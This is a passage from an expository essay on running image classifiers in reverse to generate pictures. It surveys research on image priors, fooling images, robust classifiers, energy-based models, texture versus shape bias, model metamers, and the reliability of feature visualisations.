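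Even with a good prior, the most probable image may not be typical. If images have 1,000 pixels, each varying independently around mid-grey with a variance of 1, the most probable image is plain grey, but nearly every image that occurs lies about 32 units away from it. Methods that aim for typical images therefore add random noise at every step instead of only moving towards more probable images.

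### The undetermined part of the scores

Simonyan and colleagues maximised a category's score rather than its probability. This matters because classification training can leave part of the score undetermined.

Take the half-trained network's scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the sparrow photograph. Adding 3 to all of them gives 5, 4 and 3. This multiplies each exponential by e³ and also multiplies their sum by e³, so the probabilities stay the same. The amount added can even vary from image to image. If f_k(x) is the score for category k, then for any function g(x),

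e^(f_bird(x) + g(x)) / Σ e^(f_k(x) + g(x)) = e^(f_bird(x)) / Σ e^(f_k(x))

because e^(g(x)) cancels. The error that training reduces depends only on the probabilities, so no amount of labelled data can determine g.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that g nevertheless changes the gradient of every score, and so changes where a search goes. In the one-pixel example, the scores x and −x give the best possible classifier, and a search on the first score makes the pixel brighter without limit. Adding −x²/2 to both scores gives the first score a peak at 1. Adding −(x − 5)²/2 instead puts the peak at 6. Inverting these three classifiers therefore gives three different results, even though they classify every image identically.

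The term −x²/2 is missing from the classifier because it describes how brightness spreads around the average, and that spread is the same in both categories. A classifier has to capture how much more likely an image is in one category than in another, and whatever the categories have in common cancels out of that comparison. ImageNet's 1,000 categories have much less in common than these two, but they all consist of photographs, so the difference between a photograph and static also cancels out.

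Given all this freedom, the score gradients of real networks are surprisingly orderly. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested an explanation. If the exponential of a score is read as an unscaled estimate of P(x | category), every classifier contains an implicit model of what its categories look like, and ordinary training may happen to bring this model fairly close to the truth. They tested part of this idea on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. When they added a training term that pulled the implicit model towards the real photographs, the gradients became more structured and explained the network's output better. Weakening the match between the model and the photographs had the opposite effect. The extra term reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. The experiment supports the link between the match and the gradients, but it does not explain why ordinary training would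 produce a match.

They concluded that pictures made by maximising scores come from the implicit model and may reveal little about the probabilities on which the network's answers depend. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use inversion to learn how a network classifies. It matters less for whether the picture comes from the classifier, since the implicit model is still stored in the classifier's weights. But a recognisable picture of a bird could contain details that do not affect whether the network answers "bird".

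### Classifier guidance

Engineers who simply want good pictures can get the two terms of Bayes' rule from two networks. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) builds on a method of this kind that Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol proposed in 2021, called classifier guidance. Each denoising step of a diffusion model moves the image in a direction that makes it more probable as an image. A classifier trained on noisy pictures adds a second push, towards the chosen category. The combined direction is

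gradient of log P(x) + w × gradient of log P(bird | x)

With w = 1 this is Bayes' rule. Engineers often choose a larger w, which gives pictures that fit the category more clearly but vary less. Counting the classifier twice in the one-pixel example corresponds to w = 2, and the shift from 1 to 1.17 is a side effect of the extra weight.

A picture from a guided diffusion model is weak evidence of what the classifier has learned. The diffusion model has usually been trained on photographs that include birds, so even without guidance it would sometimes produce a bird, with feathers and a plausible background. The classifier only has to favour the noisy images that are already turning into birds. A better classifier can still improve the pictures. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* compares pictures made from the same random noise and label with two different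 classifiers, and the classifier trained to resist small changes to its input gave better pictures.

A later method, classifier-free guidance, uses no separate classifier. The diffusion model makes one prediction with the label and one without it, and by Bayes' rule the difference between the two predictions can replace the classifier's gradient. According to *Joint Flow Matching* (2026), this steers pictures towards a category but is not a consistent model of images and labels together.

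### Searching without a prior

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, showed what can happen when only a classifier guides the search for an image. They had hoped to get recognisable pictures. Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best image found so far for each category, makes randomly altered copies, and replaces the current best whenever the classifier gives a copy a higher confidence score. One version altered single pixels, and the other altered a small network that draws patterns with symmetries and repetitions.

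Fewer than 50 generations produced static that a classifier of handwritten digits labelled as a digit with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, with its 1,000 ImageNet categories, was harder to fool by changing pixels. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was only 21.6%, although 45 categories had an image above 99%. Using patterns instead raised the median to 88.1% in 5,000 generations. Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient steps, much as Simonyan and colleagues had done, and again reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable images.

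Many of the patterns contained some distinctive feature of the category, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball. A person who saw the label could often tell why the network had chosen it, but would not have guessed it from the image. The patterns were also not specific to one network. When Nguyen and colleagues showed them to a second copy of AlexNet, trained from a different random start, it gave the same label in about 64% of cases, though both copies were at least 99% confident in only about 6%.

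Their preferred explanation for why classifiers are fooled is that a classifier doesn't estimate P(x), the probability of an image occurring. It divides the space of all possible images into regions, and most of each region lies far from any photograph. They expected that a network that also estimated P(x) would be harder to fool, but at the time no such network could handle images as varied as ImageNet's.

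As a partial remedy, the researchers retrained the classifier with an additional category for fooling images. For digits this failed even after 15 rounds. For ImageNet the classifier's median confidence in newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but partly because it had learned to detect the method used to draw them. It also put 45 of 70 perfectly recognisable pictures that people had made with the same method into the new category.

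A related failure occurs with adversarial examples, which are ordinary photographs or other inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies them. In one well-known case, a network labelled a slightly altered photograph of a lion as a library. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, report that a standard classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of thumbnail photographs in ten categories, is 96.1% accurate on ordinary test pictures and 0% accurate under a strong attack. Larger networks are also vulnerable, including CLIP, as Fort and Whitaker point out. An inversion without a prior can exploit the same weakness, because tiny changes to many pixels are often the quickest way to raise a score.

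More recent search methods find the same kind of image. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) inverted five classifiers of handwritten digits. Two were vision transformers, a modern design, with accuracies of 95.7% and 99.8%. The classifiers gave every resulting image a probability of at least 0.9 for the target digit, yet nearly all the images looked like random noise. Only those from a single-layer classifier looked somewhat like digits, and Pattichis and colleagues report that the images looked more random as the networks became more complex.

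Some of that randomness comes from the method. For the simpler networks, the researchers worked backwards through the layers, adding random changes at each one that don't affect its output. For the transformers, they started from a random image and used a procedure that can settle on a solution close to it. The experiment shows that many such solutions exist. It is weaker evidence about whether the networks also carry enough information to draw a digit, because nothing in the search favored a digit over noise.

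### Classifiers that resist small changes

The best evidence that classifiers contribute a great deal to the picture comes from changing how they are trained. In adversarial training, an algorithm looks for the small change to each training picture that most increases the classifier's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered picture. The resulting classifier is called robust because it mostly keeps its answers under such changes.

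This kind of training changes which cues are useful. Suppose bird photographs are slightly brighter than others, by 0.01, in each of 10,000 scattered pixels. An ordinary classifier can add up these differences into reliable evidence. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.03 can reverse all of them without anyone noticing, so a robust classifier has to rely on differences too large for the attacker to remove, such as the outline of a wing. A search that raises the robust classifier's score therefore has to make visible changes.

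Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared robust and standard networks of the same design, trained on the same photographs. They altered the pixels of one photograph until its embedding was close to that of a second, without adding any image prior. The result still looked like the first photograph when they used the standard network, but looked like the second when they used the robust one. The robust network also gave recognisable results when the starting image was noise, and when the target showed something outside its training categories.

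They then limited how much the pixels could change. For the standard network, some image very close to the first photograph always had nearly the same embedding as the second. For the robust network, the search could not match the second photograph's embedding until the limit was much larger than any change used in the network's training. Since the search was the same in both cases, the difference must come from the networks.

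Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used robust classifiers to fill in missing regions, turn sketches into realistic pictures and produce new pictures of any ImageNet category. Each task used gradient steps that made the target category more probable. The network that produced their ImageNet pictures was a poor classifier by ordinary standards, with an accuracy of 45%.

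Santurkar and colleagues measured the quality of their pictures in two ways, with opposite results. The Inception Score is higher when a standard classifier labels the pictures confidently and the whole set covers many categories. Their ImageNet pictures scored 259, ahead of the 233 of BigGAN, then a leading trained generator. But on FID they scored 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which often carry over from one classifier to another and so inflate the Inception Score.

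The starting images are also a hidden source of information. To get variety, Santurkar and colleagues began each search from a random blur, drawn from a bell curve with the same average and pixel correlations as the training photographs of the target category. A blur for a category photographed mostly at sea would already be blue in the right places. This bell curve is a crude model of P(x | category) that did not come from the classifier.

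The explanation for why robustness has this effect is still partly theoretical. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) examines the model of images implicit in the classifier's scores and how adversarial training changes that model near real photographs. The model's landscape becomes smoother there, so a search that follows its slope is less likely to end in noise.

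*Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) provides evidence about the undetermined term. Its experiments use a trained inverter to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's scores, and then add the same amount to every score. This shift leaves the probabilities unchanged, so classification training does not push the network to tie it to anything in the picture. Yet with a robust classifier, the shifts changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstructions and almost nothing else. The network had learned something about images in general that its training did not require.

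Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness as a prior, because researchers choose which changes the network must ignore, and they choose ones that people would ignore too. This adds human knowledge, but only about what doesn't affect a category. A robust classifier still has to learn what feathers look like and where a beak goes from its labelled photographs.

### Reading a classifier as an energy-based model

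If classification leaves one term of the scores unused, researchers can train it to do the missing job. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, proposed this. An energy-based model gives each image a number, its energy, and treats images with lower energy as more probable:

P(x) = e^(−E(x)) / Z

Grathwohl and colleagues define the energy of an image x with a label k as minus the classifier's score for that label, f_k(x). The probability of the image and label together is then P(x, k) = e^(f_k(x)) / Z, where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 and is usually impossible to compute. Adding up over the labels gives P(x) = Σ_k e^(f_k(x)) / Z. Dividing P(x, k) by P(x) gives back the classifier's usual probabilities, so the model still contains the ordinary classifier.

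For the sparrow photograph, the exponentials of the scores 2, 1 and 0 add up to about 11.1. Adding 3 to each score doesn't change the probabilities of the labels, but it multiplies this sum, and therefore the probability of the photograph itself, by about 20.

Grathwohl and colleagues wrote that they had found "a generative model hidden within every standard discriminative model". The formula can be applied to any such classifier, but an ordinary classifier's scores may not give a useful model of images. In the one-pixel example, the scores x and −x give a sum of e^x + e^(−x), which grows without limit as x moves away from zero in either direction. As a model of images, this perfect classifier implies that the most extreme images are the most common.

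They therefore trained the network on P(x) as well. At each step, they used gradient steps with added random noise to generate images to which the current network assigned high probability. Training then raised the energy of these images and lowered that of real photographs, until the two sets became hard to tell apart. The resulting network, called JEM, classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard classifier. Its generated pictures had an FID of 38.4, worse than the 25.5 of a dedicated generator of the time.

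*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes the energy in such a network as encoding a learned image prior. After joint training, the classifier and the prior are the same network, so it makes little sense to ask which of them produced the picture, though we can still ask which part of the training made it possible.

Jiang and colleagues' ablation on CIFAR-10 bears on this question. They trained one design of network with different combinations of terms:

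| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of the classifier only | 89.0% | 63.0% | 173.5 |
| Plus a term that matches the energies of altered and original photographs | 89.8% | 64.7% | 42.6 |
| Plus a term for P(x) as well | 90.4% | 64.6% | 39.7 |

The three networks classify images nearly equally well, but the first is very poor at generating them. Most of the improvement came from the term for altered photographs, and the term for P(x) itself added little. The comparison is imperfect because the first network's training collapsed after 41 rounds, while the other runs finished.

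The same paper reports an even starker difference for WEAT, an earlier robust classifier. Its FID was 30.7 when its searches began from images built with principal component analysis, which summarizes the main ways a set of images varies, and 177.9 when they began from the starting images that Jiang and colleagues used for the other methods. The classifier's weights were the same in both cases, so neither number should be taken as a measure of what WEAT had learned about its ten categories.

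Until recently all of this worked only on thumbnails. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, reached ImageNet pictures of 256×256 pixels. They start with a robust classifier and then also train it to tell real photographs from images that its own search has produced from unrelated pictures. Their largest network matches VAR-d16, a strong dedicated generator, and beats ADM-G, Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier-guided diffusion model. So a network with a classifier's architecture can produce pictures as good as those of some purpose-built systems, provided that part of its training teaches it what real images look like.

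With the added training, the network learns only which images are possible, not which are common. Yin and colleagues show that, at the theoretical optimum, it gives the same energy to every image that can occur. The training is a yes-or-no classification task, similar to the extra category of fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues tried, except that it keeps generating new fakes as the network improves. Whether a network trained on labels "contains" an image prior therefore depends a good deal on the labels, because the difference between photographs and noise no longer cancels if one label means "not a photograph".

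Energy-based models trained purely as generators do better still. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (Lee, Gladstone and Du, 2026) reports an FID of 3.82 on ImageNet at 256×256 pixels. The model works on compressed codes for images instead of pixels, and a separate vision network supervises its internal states during training. The result is a good indication of what energy-based models can do, but it has little bearing on what a network learns from classifying.

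### Dividing the credit

In principle, the classifier supplies what distinguishes a category from the others on its list, and the prior supplies what all the categories have in common. One of Santurkar and colleagues' experiments comes close to separating the two. They trained a robust classifier only to tell horses from zebras, then used it to turn photographs of horses into zebras. The classifier added the stripes, and the photograph already contained the animal, its pose and the field behind it.

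With 1,000 categories, the features that distinguish them include much more of each object, and Engstrom and colleagues' results indicate that a robust classifier has enough of these features to produce recognisable pictures with no added prior. The case is weaker for standard classifiers. A search without a prior usually gives noise, so the prior is needed at least to select a recognisable picture from the many images with the same score. But the prior doesn't necessarily supply what the picture shows. A preference for smooth images contains no information about birds, so if it leads to a picture of a bird, the bird must have come from the classifier. A decoder trained on millions of photographs may contain that information, so the bird could have come from the decoder instead.

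The split between the classifier and the prior can't be expressed as a general percentage. The two terms of Bayes' rule add up, so one could measure how far each moved the image in a single step of a single search. Over a whole search their contributions mix, because the prior's early changes to the image affect what the classifier contributes later. The undetermined term in the scores makes the two harder still to separate, since it may already contain a partial prior.

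The easiest way to isolate the classifier's contribution is to change only the target, for example from "bird" to "dog", and keep the starting image, the prior and the number of steps the same. If neither the prior nor the starting image depends on the target, every difference between the two pictures comes from the classifier. Santurkar and colleagues did this when they drove the same photographs towards different categories, and the results resembled the new categories. Their pictures from random blurs lack this control, because each category started from its own blurs.

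Another control would replace the trained classifier with one of the same design trained on shuffled labels. If the pictures still looked like birds, the likeness would come from the prior. For a learned prior, the strictest control would remove every photograph of a bird from the prior's training data but keep them in the classifier's. The stack of resolutions in Direct Ascent Synthesis automatically meets this condition because it contains no photographs. The full method of D'Orazio and colleagues does not, because it retrieves stored pictures that match the prompt.

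The choice of judge matters as much as the choice of control. Images that fool one network can also fool another, and a set of Santurkar and colleagues' pictures scored higher than BigGAN's with a standard classifier but did much worse on FID. The judges should therefore be people who don't know the target category and have to name what they see.

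## Do the pictures show the category, or only cues that go with it?

When Mordvintsev and colleagues ran an image classifier in reverse for the category "dumbbell" in 2015, the pictures showed dumbbells but also the muscular arms of weightlifters. The researchers concluded that the network had not fully separated what matters about a dumbbell from what doesn't, and guessed that it had never been shown one without an arm holding it.

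The arms suggest that something arm-like raises the network's "dumbbell" score, but not how much the network depends on it. Suppose that 95% of dumbbell photographs clearly show a bar with weights at both ends, against 0.01% of other photographs, and that 60% of dumbbell photographs show an arm, against 5% of others. If the two cues are independent and there are 1,000 equally common categories, the best possible classifier using only these cues gives the following probabilities:

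| What the picture shows | Probability of "dumbbell" |
|---|---|
| Bar with weights and an arm | 99.1% |
| Bar with weights, no arm | 80% |
| Arm only | 0.06% |

A search for the highest probability will always add an arm, because an arm always raises the probability. But this classifier would usually recognise a dumbbell lying on the floor, and would almost never mistake a bare arm for one. A different network could depend mostly on the arm and still produce the same picture. Someone would have to test the two networks on dumbbells without arms and arms without dumbbells to tell them apart, and Mordvintsev and colleagues report no such test.

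The arm may accurately reflect the training photographs. If most of them show an arm, a typical picture from the category does too. The label "dumbbell" applies to a whole photograph and doesn't show where the dumbbell ends and the weightlifter begins. A person knows that a dumbbell is still a dumbbell after the weightlifter puts it down, and on an inferential account that knowledge could be part of having the concept.

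### Shortcuts and texture

The arm is an example of a shortcut, a cue that goes with a category in the training data but does not define it. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) argue that simple classification doesn't require abstract concepts, because a network can use shortcuts instead. They also warn that wing-like shapes in an inverted picture don't prove that the network represents wings. The picture probably also contains other small patterns that people overlook but the network may use.

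The most widely studied cue of this kind is surface texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) compared texture with shape as cues. CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, were then the standard design for image classifiers. The researchers took 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures such as elephant skin, all of which four standard networks classified correctly. They then used an algorithm called style transfer to combine the shape from one picture with the texture from another, producing 1,280 images, including a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing, and chose one of 16 categories.

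When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 95.9% of the time for people and 22.1% of the time for ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

A classifier can do well on ImageNet without using overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues report that a network limited to patches of 9×9 pixels, far too small to show how the parts of an object fit together, still had the right category among its top five answers for 70% of ImageNet pictures. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The patch network scored only 10% on these pictures, even after training on them. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures classified by shape 81% of the time in the original experiment, so the same design can learn to rely on either texture or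 shape, depending on the training pictures.

Texture is weaker evidence than the weightlifter's arm that a network lacks concepts. Elephants have wrinkled grey skin wherever they are, and a prototype of an elephant would include it. But a network that relied on skin alone would also classify an elephant-skin handbag as an elephant.

### Shape bias in 2025 and 2026

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found faults in the original experiment. The texture filled the background as well as the object, and it brought colours and bits of outline with it. Participants also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards judging by shape.

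Burgert and colleagues instead damaged one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Cutting a picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its overall shape, and a 6×6 grid disrupts local shapes too. A smoothing filter weakens texture. They tested 20 people and a range of networks on 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the undamaged pictures.

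| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

On this test, the basic ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape, and CLIP's results are close to people's. The test somewhat understates reliance on texture, because the filter leaves about half of the texture in place by Burgert and colleagues' measure. Shuffling also creates edges that no photograph contains. Modern training often includes pictures with blocks cut out, which may prepare a network for shuffled ones.

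Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the original images are hard to recognise. When ImageNet-trained CNNs could choose from their full list of categories, they identified the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. The usual score also measures only the ratio of shapes to textures recognised, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

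Kim and colleagues built a cleaner set of images, each showing either a shape or a texture. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this set and 0.77 on the original images, where 0.5 means no preference. The new test measures how well a network can use each cue by itself, so it doesn't directly contradict the finding of a preference for texture when the two conflict. OpenCLIP (a family of CLIP models) and DINOv2 (a family of networks trained on images without labels) preferred shape.

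A network that prefers shape may still be responding only to parts such as beaks and wings, however they are arranged. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues tested whether networks use the arrangement of parts in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). They used a diffusion model to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it recognises both pictures, which guessing among the nine categories would achieve less than 2% of the time.

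The 86 networks tested ranged from almost no success to nearly human performance. A vision transformer trained on labels got 23.6% of the pairs right, while SigLIP, which learned from captions as CLIP did, got 77.8%. The two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 76.4% and 75.0%. Adversarial training and training on repainted pictures made little or no difference, though the latter had greatly raised shape bias in the earlier experiment. The weakness in label-trained networks fits what Mahendran and Vedaldi saw when they inverted one and got the right parts of a flamingo scattered around the picture.

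In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on pictures that were blurred, pale and low in contrast at first and gradually sharpened, to imitate how human vision develops from birth to age 25. A ResNet-50 trained this way on 1.5 million images chose the shape 90% of the time on the original conflict images, up from 34% with ordinary training. Four-year-olds also choose the shape 90% of the time, and adults 96%. A milder version of the training reached 70%, with slightly better accuracy than ordinary training. Low contrast early in training contributed much more to the preference for shape than blur did.

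Those scores come from the test that Burgert and Kim and their colleagues criticise, but Lu and colleagues also ran a second test, in which the layout of a natural scene forms an abstract shape. Their most shape-oriented network recognised 36.2% of the shapes, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 21.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a multimodal model that is now several generations old. So texture bias depends on how a network was trained and how researchers measure it, and the strongest networks in these studies use the arrangement of parts about as well as people do. But many of the classifiers used for inversion are older, and their pictures are subject to the weaknesses of label-trained networks.

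### Images that a network treats as equivalent

Metamers are physically different lights that look the same colour to a person because they produce the same response in the eye. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They used Mahendran and Vedaldi's feature inversion without an image prior, starting from noise and adjusting it to match the activity that a natural image produces at one stage of the network.

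In these networks each stage receives its input from the stages before it, so two images that match at one stage also match at every later stage. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if, on three measures, it matched its original far better than random pairs of images matched each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the original. They then asked people to assign each metamer to one of 16 categories.

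People recognised metamers made from a network's early stages, which looked much like the originals. With metamers from the latest stages, people did little better than guessing, and many of the images looked like noise. This held for all ten standard vision networks in the first two experiments, some of which were trained on much larger collections than ImageNet. The result was similar for two networks trained to recognise spoken words. People could not make out the words in sounds that the networks treated as equivalent to speech.

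These images are stronger evidence than the static that Nguyen and colleagues bred, which only had to receive a particular label. Here the network's late representation of a photograph of a bird is almost the same as its representation of something no person would call a bird. If its "bird" state has the function of representing birds, it is wrong very often across the space of possible images, even if it is rarely wrong on photographs.

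Feather and colleagues tested several explanations. Training on repainted pictures, which reduces texture bias, did not make the metamers more recognisable. Networks trained without category labels had the same problem, so the labels were not the cause. Adding a preference for smooth images to the search helped, but less than adversarial training did. Even with adversarial training, people often failed to recognise metamers from the networks' late stages.

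Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people could not recognise. This suggests that each network ignores some differences that its task did not require it to ignore, and that other networks trained for the same task do not ignore. This is also a problem for the sceptic, because if a network had stored only the regularities of its training photographs, a second network trained on the same photographs should have stored much the same ones. How a network responds to images very unlike photographs seems to depend partly on accidents of its design and training.

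The experiment is limited because each search started from noise and could stop at the first match. The original photograph also produces the same activity in the network's late stages. A network can therefore have a lot of information about birds and still fail to exclude things that look nothing like them.

### Pictures that change what people and monkeys see

Other experiments have found that some pictures made with networks do affect people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo started with photographs of animals in nine broad categories. They used a classifier to alter each photograph by up to a fixed amount, either towards a chosen category or away from the right one. People then saw the altered photograph for 0.2 seconds and picked one of the nine categories.

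The limit on the size of the changes was well below the usual distance between two photographs. When a standard classifier guided the changes, people still reported the original animal. When a robust classifier guided them, about 90% of reports at the largest change within the limit no longer named the original animal. Changes aimed at a particular category led people to choose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, had no such effect.

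If a dog photograph now contains visible bits of a bird, a person who reports a bird has hardly been fooled. The result matters for inversion because the changes that raise a robust classifier's "bird" score also make people see a bird. The agreement isn't complete, since people typically needed about twice as much change as a second robust classifier did. When the search began from noise, people chose the target category 70% of the time, but the pictures for some categories were often unconvincing. People were also choosing among nine animals, which is much easier than naming an unknown picture.

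These results are consistent with the metamer experiments, which also found a large difference between standard and robust networks. Gaziv and colleagues looked for image changes that affected people, whereas Feather and colleagues looked at changes that left a network's response the same.

Even a standard classifier has something in common with a monkey's visual system. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) recorded from sites in V4, an area midway along the brain's pathway for recognising objects. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses their recordings, reports that three macaques viewed 640 grey-scale images and that the team predicted each site's activity from AlexNet's internal activity. The team then searched for images that the model predicted would activate a chosen site especially strongly.

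When the monkeys saw these images, the chosen sites fired more strongly than they had for natural images. Bashivan and colleagues also had some success in raising or lowering the activity of several sites independently, even when the sites responded to overlapping parts of the picture. AlexNet had learned only to label photographs, so training for that task must produce some features that resemble those of a primate brain. But V4 responds to parts and patterns, and an image that strongly activates one site need not look like any object. The result is therefore evidence more about the features that make up a category than about the category itself.

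### Running a person in reverse

Nobody can calculate the gradient of a living brain's response, so *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) used a method that doesn't need one. The firing rate of a monkey's neuron took the place of a classifier's score. Researchers showed the monkey a batch of images, measured the rate for each one, and had an algorithm use the results to propose new images. Trained generators made the images, so here too the generator's contribution has to be separated from the neuron's.

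A method called reverse correlation works from a person's answers alone, without a generator. In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns (2003) showed people white noise. Observers in one experiment firmly believed that they had seen the letter S, and those in the other that they had seen a smile on a face. The noise contained neither, except for chance resemblances. From the noise images each person had accepted, Gosselin and Schyns produced a picture of the pattern that person had been looking for.

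The two-pixel network from earlier shows how this works. Its score for "bird" was 2a − b, so its gradient was (2, −1). Suppose an observer uses the same formula and answers "yes" when the result is above zero. If each pixel of the noise follows a bell curve around mid-grey with a variance of 1, the "yes" images average (0.71, −0.36) and the "no" images average (−0.71, 0.36). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (1.43, −0.71), which is the gradient scaled down. Someone with only the images and the answers could therefore recover the observer's formula, up to scale.

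For a picture of 100×100 pixels, even a perfectly consistent observer would have to judge about 16,000 noise images before the pattern in the average was as strong as the remaining noise at a typical pixel. Averaging also recovers only what stays in one place, so if an observer accepted an S anywhere in the picture, the average would show a smear. Still, cogsci.nl, a cognitive science website, shows reasonably clear outlines of faces that a 2012 study recovered from five people in this way.

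Inversion yields rough pictures even from people who certainly know what an S or a face is, so a rough picture from a network can't show that the network lacks a concept. But inversion also works on the formula 2a − b, which nobody would credit with a concept. A recognisable picture reveals a pattern that a system's answers depend on, and whether the system has a concept depends on what else it can do. For example, the person who saw an S can also write one and name words that begin with it.

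In *You are about to see pictorial representations!* (2003), Gosselin and Schyns went further and offered the method as evidence against Zenon Pylyshyn, who denied that people superimpose picture-like representations on what they see. If Gosselin and Schyns are right, the recovered S is a little like one of Barsalou's simulations. But the method also produces a picture when applied to the formula 2a − b, which is just two weights, and nobody would say the formula has a mental image. The averages show which pixels affected the answers, but they can't establish that a picture was in the observer's mind.

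### Can the pictures be trusted?

Researchers who study the insides of networks call such pictures feature visualisations and use them to work out what a unit or category responds to. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well this works. They showed people synthetic pictures that strongly activated a feature map, which is a group of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. People then predicted which of two photographs would activate the map more.

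Participants shown the synthetic pictures were right 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so the pictures carry real information. Real photographs that strongly activated the map carried more. With those, participants were right 92% of the time and answered faster. With only one example, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic pictures and 73% for photographs. The test photographs came from opposite extremes of each map's responses, so ordinary photographs would have been harder.

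Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that the pictures can be entirely misleading. They gave a trained network a small added circuit that could tell photographs from synthetic pictures with 99.5% accuracy. One altered unit still responded to feathers in photographs, but during a search for a picture that activated it, the circuit switched the unit to a different pattern and the search produced a donut. They could also make units produce the Mona Lisa. Altering the whole last layer lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

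Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary network that nobody had tampered with, like those behind the pictures in the previous sections. They ran it in reverse to make a picture for each category, then compared the activity each picture produced in the network with the activity produced by photographs of the same category. In the first two-thirds of the network, the activity from a synthetic cat differed from that of cat photographs about as much as the activity from photographs of aeroplanes or flowers did. The similarity rose only in the last third. The network therefore processes a synthetic cat largely differently from a photograph before giving it a high "cat" score, so the picture's details are a poor guide to how the network recognises real cats.

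Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing the images with the highest and lowest responses can't guarantee a better prediction of the response to a new image than guessing the midpoint. Suppose two units have responses between 0 and 1, and both peak on the same synthetic bird. A search for the image with the highest response would produce the same picture for both, even if one unit gave 0.9 to every photograph of a bird and the other gave 0.1. The proof covers the worst case, and Borowski and colleagues' participants did much better than guessing on a real network.

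Researchers' own choices are another source of error. Explainable Intelligent Systems, a website about making AI understandable, points out that developers adjust the image prior and other settings until the pictures make sense to people. Much of this adjustment suppresses fine, repetitive patterns that strongly activate the network but mean nothing to people. The site compares this to trying different statistical analyses until a result becomes significant. A method chosen because it gives intelligible pictures can't test whether networks learn intelligible features.

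Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it. Freiesleben and König are less critical. They think a method that can be tricked correctly describes one aspect of a network, and that the mistake is to draw conclusions from it without other kinds of evidence.

A recent study in mice gives an example of a confirming experiment. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), researchers generated varied images that should excite a neuron strongly, as its best image does. They showed these to live mice, along with control images that were closer to the best image pixel by pixel. The synthetic controls produced only 55% as much activity, so the method had identified changes that the neuron tolerates, not just images similar to the best one. The equivalent experiment on a classifier is much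 easier because it needs only photographs with and without the suspected cue.

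## Are there parts inside the network that stand for things?

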